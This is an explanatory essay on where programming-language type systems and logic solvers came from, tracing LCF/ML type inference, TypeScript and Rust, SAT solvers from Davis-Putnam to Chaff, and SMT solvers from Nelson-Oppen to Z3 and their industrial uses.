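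Letting users program the proof assistant created a danger, since a faulty tactic might announce a theorem that nobody had proved. Milner's answer was an abstract type, meaning a type whose values only a fixed list of operations can create. In LCF the type was called theorem. The system supplied the axioms as ready-made theorems, along with one operation for each rule of inference. In a simplified version with one axiom and one rule, the list would be:

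```
axiom        : theorem
modus_ponens : theorem × theorem → theorem
```

The second line describes an operation that takes two theorems, "if A then B" and "A", and returns a third, "B". It fails on any other input. Nothing else in the language can produce a value of type theorem. The argument that every theorem is genuine has the same form as the loop invariant argument for Hoare's division program. The axioms are valid and each operation preserves validity, so every theorem they can produce is valid.

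If a faulty tactic tries to return the formula 0 = 1 as a theorem, the type checker rejects the program, because formulas and theorems have different types. If the tactic goes through the rules of inference but applies the wrong one, it fails or proves some other true statement. Since the theorem type guarantees that a proof took place, the system can discard the steps, which also solves the memory problem. Gordon compares discarding them to a lecturer wiping a small blackboard to make room for the rest of a proof.

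LCF stored an unproved goal in the same form as a theorem, as a list of assumptions and a formula. If its programming language, ML, had let a programmer relabel a goal as a theorem, one line of code could have made 0 = 1 a theorem, and the rules can derive anything from a contradiction. ML's types therefore had to be safe without exception. *Tactics for mechanized reasoning* (Gordon 2015) reproduces a 1984 passage in which Milner wrote that without a type discipline "we could not claim to present a viable methodology".

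The method does not protect against a mistake in the basic rules. In HOL, a later system built from LCF's code, two users independently noticed that the original rules for making definitions could introduce contradictions.

Much of ML was not new. According to *The History of Standard ML*, the language's framework came from ISWIM, which Peter Landin based on the lambda calculus in the mid-1960s. The LCF project added safe types, to guarantee theorems, and exceptions, which let a program recover when a tactic fails. Abstract types were also appearing elsewhere. James Morris argued in 1973 that only a type's prescribed operations should be able to access its values, and during the 1970s the designers of CLU, Alphard and Euclid included such types in their languages. Euclid was a language for verification, but the general idea of abstract types did not depend on LCF.

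### How a compiler infers types

Milner wanted a language that was safe but kept the freedom of Lisp, in which one function can reverse lists of numbers, words or theorems. *A Theory of Type Polymorphism in Programming* (Milner, 1978) says that this freedom led to "rather inscrutable bugs" in Lisp. The types of Algol 68 prevented these bugs but also ruled out such general functions. Milner created a type checker that catches the errors but still allows polymorphic functions, which work on many types. Programmers can usually leave the types out because the compiler infers them.

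A function called twice, which applies another function f two times to a value x, shows how this works:

```
twice f x = f (f x)
```

The compiler starts by giving everything an unknown type. Let f have type a, let x have type b, and let the final result have type c. The inner expression, f x, applies f to x. So f must be a function that accepts a value of type b, and it returns something whose type is also unknown, say d. The outer expression applies f again, this time to a value of type d, and returns the final result of type c. Writing b → d for a function from b to d, the compiler has two equations:

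```
a = b → d
a = d → c
```

Both describe the type of f, so b → d and d → c must be the same type. Two function types are the same only if they accept the same type and return the same type. Hence b = d and d = c, and all three unknowns are equal. The function f goes from b to b, x has type b, and the result has type b:

```
twice : (b → b) → b → b
```

No equation restricts b further, so it can stand for any type. If f adds one to a number, b is the type of numbers, and twice f 5 gives 7. If f reverses a list, b is a list type. If f returns the length of a list, b would have to be both a list type and the type of numbers. The equations then have no solution, and the compiler reports an error before the program runs. The error is real, because the second application of f would have to take the length of a number.

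Solving such equations is called unification, and Milner used an algorithm that Alan Robinson had devised for automatic theorem proving. Robinson's work guarantees that the solution is the most general one, so every other possible type for twice comes from replacing b with something more specific. Longer functions produce more equations. Milner's own example, which applies a function to every item in a list, needed eight conditions.

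The hard part was deciding when a function may have several types at once. Once `twice` is defined, a programmer can use it on numbers in one line and on lists in the next, with a fresh choice of `b` each time. But inside the definition, `f` is a parameter, and a parameter must keep one type throughout. Otherwise the two equations would not constrain each other, and the compiler would accept programs that fail. The restriction also excludes some harmless programs. For example, the compiler rejects a function that applies its parameter `f` to both a number and a word, even if the programmer only ever supplies an `f` that works on anything. Milner knew of such cases and wrote that he was not clear how burdensome it would be to do without them.

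Milner proved that a program accepted by the checker cannot "go wrong", such as by adding a number to a truth value. The guarantee is as narrow as in Wayne's example of tail, since the checker would also accept a version of twice with one f forgotten. When Milner's paper appeared, the LCF group had used the checker for nearly two years, and he reported that it caught a significant proportion of programming errors, though he gave no counts. In *Principal type-schemes for functional programs*, Damas and Milner later took up whether the algorithm always finds the most general type, which his paper had left open.

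### Three discoveries and one language

The logician Roger Hindley had published essentially the same method in 1969. He was working on combinatory logic, a notation for functions that uses no variables, and showed how to find the most general type of a term, without a programming language in mind. Milner wrote that he learned of Hindley's method only after doing his own work, and he credited Hindley as apparently the first to see that Robinson's algorithm suited the problem.

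James Morris, who came from programming languages, posed the problem in his 1968 thesis of designing a language in which a function could have parameters of different types in different calls. He also described how to find types by solving simultaneous equations, but he did not produce a polymorphic type system. Milner knew this work and said he had taken the idea further, so his discovery was independent of Hindley's but not of Morris's.

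By the test of independent discovery, the verification programme deserves no credit for inventing type inference, because someone who was not working on verification published the method nine years before Milner's paper. The theory of polymorphism has a similar history. Jean-Yves Girard introduced a more powerful polymorphic calculus in 1971 to prove a result in logic, and John Reynolds independently introduced it in 1974 for programming languages.

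Hindley published his method in a mathematics journal, and neither his paper nor Morris's thesis led to a programming language. Milner extended the method to a language with local declarations and proved that it was safe there. Other researchers in the 1970s, including David Gries and Narain Gehani, also wanted controlled polymorphism, but their proposals required programmers to write the type variables themselves. Polymorphic languages would therefore probably have appeared without LCF, but nobody seems to have built one with full type inference independently of it.

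The ingredients of ML's type checker had been in print since 1969, but nobody else combined them in the seven or so years before the LCF group had a working checker, in about 1976. ML may have discouraged later rivals, but it doesn't explain why there were none in those years. The proof assistant gave the LCF group an unusual set of reasons to combine the ingredients. Its users wrote their own programs at a terminal, where declaring every type was a nuisance. They also needed general functions on lists, and one unsafe program could ruin every later proof.

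*On Understanding Types, Data Abstraction, and Polymorphism* (Cardelli and Wegner, 1985) observes that people in many fields have moved from untyped to typed systems, largely for the same reasons. It is therefore likely that someone would eventually have felt the same need without LCF, but we can't tell from this when. A reasonable guess is that LCF brought usable type inference forward by between a few years and a decade. The upper end assumes that other groups would have remained as slow to combine the ingredients as they had been before 1976.

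No one planned ML's spread beyond LCF. Milner told Berger that it happened partly because Luca Cardelli, then a student in Edinburgh, rewrote ML for a faster machine to process formulas for his thesis. The university happened to teach on that machine, and somebody decided to give ML to second-year undergraduates. Dialects multiplied during the 1980s, including Caml in France, and from 1983 Milner and others combined several of them into Standard ML. Gordon adds that designers later extended Milner's theory of types to other kinds of language, including Java and C#. Gordon had worked on LCF and was celebrating Milner's paper, so he had little reason to look for other influences on those two languages.

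### Which features owe something to proof

Hoare described the widespread appreciation of data types and strict type checking as "another triumph of theory". He argued that a type limits the values of a variable, that these limits are simple enough for a compiler to enforce, and that axioms like those of ordinary mathematics define the operations on each type. He listed practical benefits of strict checking, which helps in teaching large classes of mixed ability, is useful in mass-market languages such as Visual Basic, and protects very large programs that many people keep changing.

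Martini's history fits this badly as an account of where types came from. Compiler designers introduced them to choose machine instructions, and Hoare himself extended them to model the world. But Hoare's sentence concerns the appreciation of types, and theory may well have persuaded people to value a tool they already had. It could also have made the tool better. The two accounts largely explain different features:

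| Feature | Where it came from | Role of the aim to prove programs |
|---|---|---|
| Declared types for numbers and truth values | Algol 58, for the compiler | None |
| Records and typed references | Hoare's 1965 proposal and Simula, for modelling | Little or none |
| Types that hide how data is stored | Language research of the 1970s, and LCF | One aim among several |
| Inference of general types | Hindley and James Morris, then ML | None in the original method, large in the first working language |

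Definitions can blur this division. When asked whether static type systems count as formal methods, Wayne (2021) answered that it depends on the system, though all of them prove some formal properties of a program. If every type check counts as a formal method, the field gets credit for Algol 58 by definition, even though its designers were not trying to verify programs. A definition this broad obscures the question of what the ambition contributed.

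The trading firm Jane Street illustrates how valuable the last row of the table can be. In 2026 one of its staff wrote that he had told people for 25 years that the firm was not interested in formal methods, because they cost too much outside special cases such as hardware. In the same post, he credited type systems, which he called "a kind of lightweight formal method", with an enormous amount of benefit. Jane Street programs mainly in OCaml, a descendant of Caml, which Gérard Huet's group had developed for its own work on machine-assisted proof, so the firm was relying on a byproduct of research into proofs that it considered too expensive for most of its own work. This is one firm's judgement of its own practice, and the relevant benefit is how much more OCaml gave it than another typed language would have.

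### TypeScript and Rust

TypeScript, which Microsoft released in 2012, adds types to JavaScript, the language of web pages. Companies already had enormous amounts of JavaScript that worked without types, and a strict checker would have rejected much of it. Microsoft's published design goals therefore name a sound, provably correct type system as something the designers were not trying to achieve. They wanted a balance between correctness and productivity. The following program shows one result:

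```
const dogs: Dog[] = [rex];
const animals: Animal[] = dogs;
animals.push(tom);
dogs[1].bark();
```

The second line gives the list of dogs a second name and treats it as a list of animals, which seems reasonable because every dog is an animal. The third line uses that name to add Tom, a cat, and the fourth calls `bark` on the second "dog", so the program fails when it runs. TypeScript's compiler accepts all four lines. A sound checker would have to reject the second or third line, and would then also reject many programs that pass a list of dogs to a function that only reads it.

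In LCF this choice would have been unacceptable, because one flaw in the type system could make every theorem worthless. On a web page it lets a few errors through, but the checker still catches many others and helps the programmer's editor suggest names. TypeScript is unsound and lets programmers add types gradually because it has to accommodate existing code. The ML tradition helps explain its polymorphic functions and type inference, although TypeScript infers less than ML and programmers normally declare the types of parameters. Anders Hejlsberg, TypeScript's lead designer, had earlier designed C#, one of the languages in which Gordon sees Milner's influence.

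Rust, by contrast, made its guarantees stricter than those of most widely used languages. A programmer at Mozilla, which makes the Firefox browser, began it as a personal project in 2006, and Mozilla later supported it. Browsers need fast code with close control over memory, so developers had mostly written them in C++. A C++ program can keep using memory after freeing it, which causes crashes and lets attackers in. Many other languages avoid this with a garbage collector, which finds unused memory while the program runs, but collection takes time and makes delays harder to predict.

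Rust's compiler prevents the error by keeping track of ownership. Each value has one owner at a time, and the program frees the memory when the owner goes out of use:

```
let a = vec![1, 2, 3];
let b = a;
println!("{}", a[0]);
```

The first line creates a list that a owns. The second transfers ownership to b, so the compiler rejects the third line because a is no longer valid. If both variables owned the list, the program would free the same memory twice. A function can borrow a value through a reference without taking ownership, and the compiler rejects any program in which the reference might outlast the value.

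These rules draw on two bodies of research. Linear types, which require a program to use a value exactly once, come from the linear logic that Girard published in 1987, again for reasons internal to logic. Rust relaxes the requirement to at most once. A region is a block of memory that a program frees all at once. In the 1990s Mads Tofte and Jean-Pierre Talpin showed how an ML compiler could work out which region each value belongs in, so that programs didn't need a garbage collector. Researchers at AT&T and Cornell then applied regions to C in an experimental language called Cyclone, where a pointer's type records the region it points into. Rust's rule against references that outlast their values comes largely from this work.

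The encyclopedia entry *ML (programming language)* lists Cyclone and Rust among the languages ML influenced. Rust's creator wrote its first compiler in OCaml, which is more direct evidence. Tofte had been Milner's student and helped define Standard ML, so one line of descent runs from LCF through ML and regions to Cyclone and Rust. The people involved had different aims, such as saving memory or making C safer, and LCF deserves only a small share of the credit for the result.

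The needs of browser programmers explain why somebody wanted Rust and why it has no garbage collector, but not why it enforces ownership through types. C++ programmers had had the same needs for decades and had dealt with them mainly through conventions and library classes, which a compiler does little to enforce.

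## Logic solvers

A type checker is fast because its designers limit the properties it checks. Logic solvers handle harder problems. A formula with 300 true/false variables has more possible assignments than the observable universe has atoms, and no known method avoids an exponential search in the worst case. Yet an ordinary computer can now solve many industrial formulas with hundreds of thousands of clauses, and a large share of software-checking tools depend on this ability.

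The two main families of solver have different origins. SAT solvers, which handle only true/false variables, came from mathematical logic and chip testing. SMT solvers also handle numbers, arrays and functions, and their central method came from people building a program verifier.

### How a SAT solver searches

Most SAT solvers take a formula as a list of clauses. A clause joins variables or their negations with "or", and every clause in the list has to be true. Here are three:

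```
not a or b
not b or c
not b or not c
```

The solver guesses the value of one variable and works out what follows. Suppose it starts with a = true. Then "not a" in the first clause is false, so b must be true. With b true, the second clause forces c to be true. But then both halves of the third clause are false, which is a conflict. Researchers call the forced steps unit propagation.

The simplest response is to undo the guess and try a = false. That satisfies the first clause and leaves b open. If the solver guesses b = true, it hits the same conflict between the second and third clauses. It tries b = false only after that, which solves the problem whatever the value of c.

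A modern solver looks for the cause of the conflict. The second clause required c to be true and the third required it to be false, and both requirements came from b alone. The solver therefore adds "not b" as a fourth clause and returns to the point before its guess, a method called conflict-driven clause learning. Now b is false, the first clause forces a to be false, and the solver doesn't need to guess about either again. The new clause follows from the old ones, so adding it cannot remove any solutions. The solver could also have traced the conflict back to its guess and recorded "not a". That is equally true but less useful, because "not b" implies "not a" through the first clause, but the reverse doesn't hold.

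Learning the clause saves one wrong guess in a formula this small. But suppose the three clauses belong to a large formula, and the solver has guessed 20 unrelated variables before it reaches a. If conflicts elsewhere keep forcing it to revise those guesses, a solver without learning may repeat the conflict over b for each of their more than a million combinations, while a solver with the learned clause reaches it only once. The analysis also shows how far to backtrack, so the solver can skip over guesses that had nothing to do with the failure.

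Malik and Zhang (2009), in *Boolean Satisfiability from Theoretical Hardness to Practical Success*, considered formulas with a million variables within reach of solvers. Such a formula has 2 to the power of a million assignments. In a day, a solver can visit perhaps a billion points in the search, a negligible fraction of the total. It succeeds because formulas from real problems, which nobody designed to be difficult, have a structure that lets a few learned clauses rule out enormous regions of the search space.

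### Davis and Putnam's summer money

The basic search dates from 1962 and grew out of work by two logicians, Martin Davis and Hilary Putnam, who were mainly interested in the tenth problem on David Hilbert's 1900 list. The problem is to find a method that can decide whether any given polynomial equation has a solution in whole numbers. Davis and Putnam spent their summers on it in the late 1950s. De Mol, Matiyasevich and colleagues (2025), in *Martin Davis*, quote a letter in which Putnam recalled that no mathematical problem had ever absorbed him so much. The two came close to showing that no such method exists, and others later completed the proof.

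Davis (2007), in *SAT*, explained how they paid for those summers. They assumed that nobody would fund such a long shot, so they wrote a proposal on procedures for proving theorems in first-order logic, the logic of statements about all objects or some objects. It was too late in the year for the usual agencies, so on a tip they sent it to the National Security Agency. The agency agreed to pay if they left it out of their report and worked on satisfiability instead of first-order logic. The report they submitted in 1958 already contained all the procedures that later solvers combined. In 1959 the Air Force paid for another summer, which they again spent largely on Hilbert's problem. Since the proposal had promised theorem proving, they "hastily concocted" a paper from the previous year's work.

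*A Computing Procedure for Quantification Theory*, published by Davis and Putnam in 1960, again aimed at first-order logic. Its procedure proves a theorem by assuming that the theorem is false and looking for a contradiction among particular cases. Suppose that 0 has some property, and that x + 1 has it whenever x does. To prove that 2 has the property, the procedure assumes that it does not and writes out two cases of the general rule: if 0 has it then 1 has it, and if 1 has it then 2 has it. The procedure treats "0 has the property", "1 has the property" and "2 has the property" as three true/false variables, and a satisfiability test shows that the assumptions cannot all hold. If the first cases produce no contradiction, the procedure adds more.

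Checking satisfiability was thus a subroutine, and earlier programs had been very slow at it. One by Paul Gilmore ran for 21 minutes on an IBM 704 without settling a formula that Davis and Putnam then settled by hand in 30 minutes.

Davis and Putnam's original procedure removed one variable at a time, without guessing, by combining every clause that contains the variable with every clause that contains its negation. In the three clauses above, removing c combines the second with the third and gives "not b", the same clause that conflict analysis finds. If 100 clauses contain c and 100 contain "not c", removing c can produce 10,000 new clauses. Davis and Putnam expected this to rarely be a problem in practice. But when two student programmers at New York University, George Logemann and Donald Loveland, put the procedure on a computer, formulas with thousands of clauses filled its memory. Davis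 and the two students replaced the removal step with a split into two cases, one for each value of a variable, and kept the waiting cases on tape. Most SAT solvers still search this way, with learning added.

The ambitious goal that led to a useful tool in this case was to settle a question in number theory. The sponsors were paying for more modest work, which produced the tool. All of this was written up by 1958, nine years before Floyd's paper.

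### From chip testing to a student project

For a long time the algorithm was of little use to industry. As late as 1989, a solver that handled a few hundred clauses on a research workstation was impressive. Demand for better solvers came largely from chip makers.

One of their problems was testing finished chips. A manufacturing flaw may leave a wire stuck at 0. To detect it, an engineer needs an input for which the sound circuit and the flawed one produce different outputs. Each gate in a circuit performs a logical operation such as "and" or "not", so the condition that the two outputs differ can be written directly as a formula. Any solution of the formula is a test for the flaw. If there is no solution, the flaw can never affect the output.

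João Marques Silva came to satisfiability through problems like this. His 1995 doctoral thesis at the University of Michigan, *Search Algorithms for Satisfiability Problems in Combinational Switching Circuits*, listed four uses for a solver: generating tests, analysing timing, testing for delays, and logic verification, which checks whether a circuit computes the right function. Only the last belongs to formal methods. He observed that people who wrote search programs for circuits had treated conflicts as a bad sign, and proposed using them as information. A Fulbright grant and the Portuguese state research agency supported him.

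The thesis produced a solver called GRASP. *GRASP*, a 1996 paper by Marques Silva and his supervisor Karem Sakallah, described the solver's conflict analysis in full and acknowledged a grant from the National Science Foundation. The idea of jumping back over irrelevant guesses was older. The paper traces it to artificial intelligence and cites, among other works, a 1977 program by Richard Stallman and Gerald Sussman that analysed electrical circuits. The solver tied the idea closely to unit propagation and kept the learned clauses for the rest of the search.

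GRASP's gains were large on the problems it was designed for. On one set of 149 formulas about chip faults, it solved them all in a total of about two minutes. TEGUS, a specialised test-generation program, solved 53 within a limit of 10,000 seconds per formula, and POSIT, another recent solver, solved 64. Conflict analysis adds computation, though, and did not always save time overall. On a set of ten formulas from elsewhere, TEGUS finished all ten in under five minutes, while GRASP ran out of time on one.

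Matthew Moskewicz and Conor Madigan developed Chaff, the next big advance, for their undergraduate senior projects at Princeton and over the following summer. According to Princeton University's *Students' software could increase reliability of computer chips* (2001), their professor, Sharad Malik, was amazed that they had managed it "when so many people had been looking at this problem for so long". The scientific paper on Chaff names no funder.

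In *Chaff*, Moskewicz, Madigan and colleagues attributed the speed to careful engineering, since their conflict analysis closely followed GRASP's. They had noticed that solvers usually spend more than 90 percent of their time on unit propagation. The obvious way to program it is to count the false parts of each clause, but the solver may then have to update the count for a ten-part clause nine times before the clause forces a value. Chaff instead watches any two parts of each clause that are not yet false. While neither is false, the clause cannot force a value, so the solver can ignore it. When one becomes false, the solver looks for another part that is not false to watch, and if there is none, the remaining watched part has to be true. Undoing a guess requires no work on the clauses.

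The other improvement was in choosing which variable to guess next. Chaff counts how often each variable or its negation appears in the clauses, including learned ones, and regularly divides all the counts by a constant. Recent conflicts therefore affect the choice more than old ones, which keeps the search on the part of the problem where it has been getting stuck.

Chaff was no better than its rivals on easy formulas, but it was ten to a hundred times faster on hard ones. In one set of 100 formulas from microprocessor verification, GRASP and another solver, SATO, each failed to solve 19 of the first 20 they tried within the limit of 1,000 seconds per formula. Chaff solved all 100 in a total of 52 minutes.

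Solvers kept improving, and a chart by Malik and Zhang shows that GRASP needed more than 500 times as long as the best solver of 2007. Faster computers helped too, but when researchers later ran twenty-year-old solvers on new machines and new solvers on twenty-year-old machines, they found that better algorithms had contributed at least as much. In 2009 Hoare called the progress in automated proof spectacular and said he had not expected it. He estimated that better algorithms had made the search for proofs and counterexamples at least a thousand times more efficient, and that faster and cheaper machines brought the total improvement to roughly a trillionfold, though he admitted that this was a crude multiplication. Mechanical proof had been part of the plan for program verification since Floyd, so Hoare's surprise shows that even one of the field's founders had not been looking where the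 improvement came from.

### Planners, bounded checks and competitions

Besides chip makers, researchers in artificial intelligence used SAT solvers to make plans, for instance for a robot. To find out whether the robot could reach a goal within, say, ten steps, they wrote a formula with a separate copy of the variables for each step. Engineers used the same approach to check whether a chip design could reach a faulty state within a fixed number of clock cycles. This is called bounded model checking, and it became a major source of demand for solvers around 1999. Every extra cycle adds another copy of the circuit, so the formulas soon had tens of thousands of variables. Solvers with conflict-driven learning handled them up to a hundred times faster than any other method.

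Planning also encouraged local search solvers, which start with random values and keep flipping one variable at a time to satisfy more clauses. They can find a solution very quickly, which is all planning requires. But they can never show that no solution exists, which is usually the result engineers hope for in verification because it means there is no counterexample. If solvers had been used only for planning, they might have developed mainly through local search, but chip engineers needed solvers that could both find solutions and show that none existed.

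Competitions made the results comparable. A 1993 competition introduced a standard file format that solvers still use, so anybody could run a new program on everyone else's formulas. Regular competitions began in 2002, when only four of the 19 solvers used conflict-driven learning. According to the SAT Research Group at Princeton University, its own version of Chaff was the best complete solver (one that can also prove that there is no solution) in the industrial and handmade categories that year, and it won the industrial category again in 2004. A solver called MiniSat then did much to spread the design, because its code was free, short and easy to extend.

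### Whether SAT solvers needed verification

The full-correctness programme seems to have had little to do with any of this. The algorithm came first and had another purpose. The inventor of GRASP was mostly working on chip faults and delays. In 1997, a year after GRASP, Roberto Bayardo and Robert Schrag published a solver with similar methods, which they had taken from research on constraint satisfaction. Conflict-driven learning would therefore probably have arrived only slightly later if nobody had wanted to test chips.

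The demand was also specific, because chip designers had particular formulas that they could not solve. Princeton University said in 2001 that whole businesses existed to develop tools for checking chips.

However, the formulas on which Chaff did best came from work on full correctness, applied to hardware. Miroslav Velev had produced them at Carnegie Mellon University while proving that complex processors execute their instructions correctly. They gave the Princeton group hard, realistic problems to optimise for, and a solver writer who sees only easy problems has no reason to invent a better way of watching clauses. But bounded model checking was already producing large formulas too, so Chaff or something like it would probably have appeared within a year or two without Velev's.

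In 2009 the main conference on computer-aided verification gave its award to the creators of GRASP and Chaff. The field used these solvers but had not produced them, though the award might suggest that it had.

### How Nelson and Oppen made solvers cooperate

The proof of Hoare's division program needs only arithmetic. Most programs also use arrays, records and pointers, and their verification conditions mix statements about all of these. By the 1970s there were good decision procedures, methods that always reach a correct yes-or-no answer, for several individual kinds of data, but none could handle a mixture.

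Suppose a program reads an array at positions x and y and has already established that x ≤ y and y ≤ x. The two readings must agree. To prove it, a verifier asks whether they could differ. Writing f(x) for the content of the array at position x, the question is whether these three statements can all be true:

```
x ≤ y
y ≤ x
f(x) ≠ f(y)
```

A procedure for arithmetic can use the first two lines but has no rules for f. A procedure for functions can use only the third line, because its one rule is that equal inputs give equal outputs, which doesn't cover ≤. Neither procedure finds a contradiction, since each part can be satisfied on its own. The arithmetic holds when x and y are both 3, and the third line holds when x = 1, y = 2, f(1) = 10 and f(2) = 20.

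Greg Nelson and Derek Oppen of Stanford University solved the problem in their 1979 paper *Simplification by Cooperating Decision Procedures*. Each procedure keeps its own statements and passes on only the equalities between shared variables that follow from them. Here the arithmetic procedure derives x = y from the first two lines and passes it on. The function procedure derives f(x) = f(y), which contradicts the third line, so the three statements cannot all be true and the readings agree.

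When a single expression mixes two kinds of data, the method replaces the inner part with a new variable. For f(x + 1), it introduces z, sends z = x + 1 to the arithmetic procedure, and sends f(z) to the function procedure. The exchange between the procedures must end, because there are finitely many equalities between shared variables to pass on. Ten shared variables, for example, form 45 pairs, so there are at most 45 such equalities.

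It is less obvious that passing on equalities is enough. The proof requires that the theories share no symbols except the equals sign and that they meet a technical condition about infinite domains. The method can also take much longer with whole numbers. If x is a whole number from 1 to 2, y = 1 and z = 2, then x must equal y or z, but neither equality follows by itself, so the method has to try both cases.

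Because the parts are independent, someone can add a new kind of data by writing one procedure for it and leaving the others alone. Nelson and Oppen's own system covered arithmetic, arrays, list structures and arbitrary functions.

### From the Stanford Pascal Verifier to Z3

This work was clearly meant for program verification. Nelson and Oppen wrote that the Stanford Pascal Verifier was already using their simplifier. The verifier generated verification conditions from Pascal programs and used the simplifier to prove them. Verification needed this mixture of data more than any other application of the time, since an ordinary program can easily combine an array, a loop counter and a record in one line.

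Robert Shostak was working on the same problem at SRI, a nearby research institute. He published a procedure for arithmetic with functions in 1979 and a more general way of combining theories in 1984. SRI used his prover in its attempt to verify SIFT, an experimental fault-tolerant computer for aircraft, so the second discovery also came from verification. This suggests that the method did not depend on Nelson and Oppen, but it doesn't show when people with other aims would have found it. Shostak's method was fast and several later systems adopted it, but its theory was less solid than Nelson and Oppen's. In 2001 Harald Rueß and Natarajan Shankar showed, in *Deconstructing Shostak*, that his algorithm and all its published variants could fail to recognise true formulas.

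Nelson later moved to the computer company DEC, where he, David Detlefs and James Saxe wrote a prover called Simplify. By then the goal had shrunk from proving programs fully correct to finding particular errors, such as reading past the end of an array. Simplify was used in tools called extended static checkers, which looked for such errors in Modula-3 and Java programs. By design, they could miss some errors. Simplify also handled statements about all objects, such as "every element is at most as large as the next", by picking particular cases that involved expressions already in the problem. This was a more selective version of what Davis and Putnam had done in 1960.

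Also at Stanford, Jerry Burch and David Dill showed in 1994 how to check the control logic of a pipelined processor, which starts new instructions before it has finished earlier ones. They represented the arithmetic unit as an unknown function f, because the control logic should deliver the right inputs to the unit whatever it computes. That made the procedure for functions useful to chip designers. In 1996 Dill's group wrote the Stanford Validity Checker, a checker for combined theories, and in 2002 a successor, CVC.

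CVC used Chaff for its search, and at this point the two histories join. The older provers had handled "and", "or" and "not" with fairly simple methods of their own. In the new design, a SAT solver treats x ≤ y, y ≤ x and f(x) = f(y) as three variables p, q and r. If it arrives at p = true, q = true and r = false, the cooperating procedures find the contradiction, and the solver adds a clause to exclude it:

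```
not p or not q or r
```

From then on, the clause works like any other learned clause. The SAT solver handles the logical combinations, and the procedures deal only with lists of plain facts.

This sequence explains why people often date the start of SMT solving too late. Computer Things puts the first SMT solver in 1998 and lists it among the events that prepared the revival of formal methods. That date is roughly right for programs that combine a theory with an efficient SAT search, but about twenty years too late for the method of combining theories, which Nelson and Oppen's prover was already using in 1979. The name "satisfiability modulo theories" (SMT) caught on in the early 2000s, and researchers began to agree on a shared input language in 2003. Anyone who starts the history in 1998 will miss the verification projects of the 1970s and see mainly the influence of SAT solvers.

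Z3 followed in 2007. Leonardo de Moura and Nikolaj Bjørner wrote it at Microsoft Research and described it a year later in *Z3: An Efficient SMT Solver*. De Moura had written solvers at SRI and Bjørner had worked on a verification system at Stanford, so Z3's developers, like its method, came from the two places where Shostak and Nelson had started. According to Computer Things, Z3 was the first SMT solver with a decent interface. It had several customers inside Microsoft, some of whom wanted to verify programs while others only wanted to find bugs.

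### What people use SMT solvers for

Hoare used to expect that a fatal accident, perhaps followed by an expensive lawsuit, would persuade software companies to take verification seriously. In his account this never happened, and what got them interested instead was attacks by hackers, who look for the inputs that no reasonable tester would try.

SAGE, a testing tool from Microsoft, uses a solver to find such inputs. For example, a program might read four characters and crash if they spell "bad!", checking them one at a time and stopping at the first mismatch. A random file of four bytes triggers the crash about once in four billion attempts. SAGE runs the program on some ordinary input, such as "good", and records the result of each check as a condition. The first condition is that the first character is not b. SAGE negates it and uses the solver to find an input that satisfies the result,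 which gives "bood". This input passes the first check and fails the second, so SAGE repeats the process and gets "baod", then "badd", and, on the fourth call to the solver, "bad!". In a real program, the conditions involve arithmetic on file lengths and memory addresses, which makes the right input much harder to guess.

In 2013 Ella Bounimova, Patrice Godefroid and David Molnar reported on six years of this work in *Billions and Billions of Constraints*. SAGE had run on hundreds of Windows applications for more than 500 machine-years. During the development of Windows 7, it had found a third of the bugs that Microsoft discovered by feeding programs altered files, and they estimated that it had saved millions of dollars. SAGE can show that a program fails on some input, but it does not prove programs correct. A program in which it finds no failure may still be wrong.

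Drivers, the programs that connect an operating system to devices such as printers, were a common cause of Windows crashes. Microsoft's Static Driver Verifier checks whether a driver follows the rules for interacting with the operating system, such as never releasing a lock it doesn't hold. Early versions relied on Simplify and similar provers, and a later one used Z3. In *SLAM2* (2010), Thomas Ball and colleagues reported that fewer than 4 percent of that version's warnings were false alarms. Computer Things describes this as using Z3 to verify Windows drivers, which is true only in a narrow sense, because a printer driver could obey every rule and still print the wrong text.

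The largest published figure for solver use comes from Amazon, where Neha Rungta titled a 2022 paper *A Billion SMT Queries a Day*, a rate of over 11,000 every second. Customers of Amazon's cloud service write policies that state who may do what with their data, and a careless policy can expose a private file to everyone. Amazon's tool Zelkova translates a policy into a formula and uses the solver to search for a request from outside the company that the policy would allow. If there is one, the customer gets a warning. If the solver proves that there is none, the result holds for every possible request. The count shows how much the solver is used but not how valuable it is, because many queries are nearly identical and most policies are probably harmless.

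Of the three, Amazon's tool is closest to the original ambition, because it proves something about all inputs. But it checks policies rather than programs. Policies are short and have an exact meaning, and the specification is often a single sentence, such as "nobody outside the company can read this", so the tool avoids most of what makes programs hard to verify.

### What could have replaced them

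Without the method that came from the verification programme, these users could have turned to three other technologies for at least some of the same problems.

Companies have long planned production and transport with optimisation solvers, which find the best values for many variables under linear constraints such as x ≤ y. These solvers can handle f if somebody names the results u = f(x) and v = f(y) and adds the condition that u = v whenever x = y. But that condition is not linear, so it requires extra yes/no variables and fixed limits on the size of every number. Most commercial optimisers also calculate with rounded numbers. A tiny error rarely matters when planning truck routes, but it can produce a false proof in verification, where "no solution found" counts as a proof. Optimisation did supply an important part of many SMT solvers, which use a version of the simplex algorithm that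 George Dantzig devised for planning in 1947.

Constraint programming searches through lists of possible values and crosses out those that cannot work. It is good at timetables, but a simple constraint solver would do badly on the example above. If x and y both range from 0 to four billion, then x ≤ y and y ≤ x rule out no individual value of either variable, so the solver starts trying values one by one. An SMT solver derives x = y in one step. This weakness matters less for finding bugs, because one working input is enough. The first published version of SAGE, in 2008, used a constraint solver called Disolver, and the team later switched to Z3. Microsoft could therefore have had a tool like SAGE without SMT, though probably a weaker one.

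The strongest alternative is translation to SAT. A computer stores an ordinary whole number in 32 or 64 bits, and each bit can be a true/false variable. In the example, x, y, f(x) and f(y) take 128 variables at 32 bits each, and the comparisons add a few hundred clauses. The logician Wilhelm Ackermann had shown by 1954 that ordinary variables can replace f, with one condition for each pair of inputs: if the inputs are equal, so are the outputs. A formula that applies f to 100 different inputs needs 4,950 such conditions, which a solver of Chaff's generation can handle without much difficulty.

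This approach works in practice. In 2004 Edmund Clarke, Daniel Kroening and Flavio Lerda published CBMC, a tool that checks C programs by translating them to SAT. Even SMT solvers, including Z3, usually translate arithmetic on machine words to SAT. CBMC is an imperfect counterexample to the claim that verification was necessary, because its creators came from model checking, which is itself part of formal methods. But their method did not build on Nelson and Oppen's, and someone in software testing could have done the same once fast SAT solvers existed.

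Translation would have hindered bug-finders only a little, but people who write proofs much more. Proofs often require results about numbers of any size, which no fixed number of bits can express, or about every element of an array of unknown length. Translation also obscures the fact that x + y equals y + x, so the solver has to derive it from the individual bits. Without SMT solvers, languages designed for verification would have required far more work by hand. Amazon would have needed another way to reason about names and wildcards in its policies. It might have used finite automata, a standard technique for matching text, but combining them with the other conditions would have meant writing a special-purpose solver.

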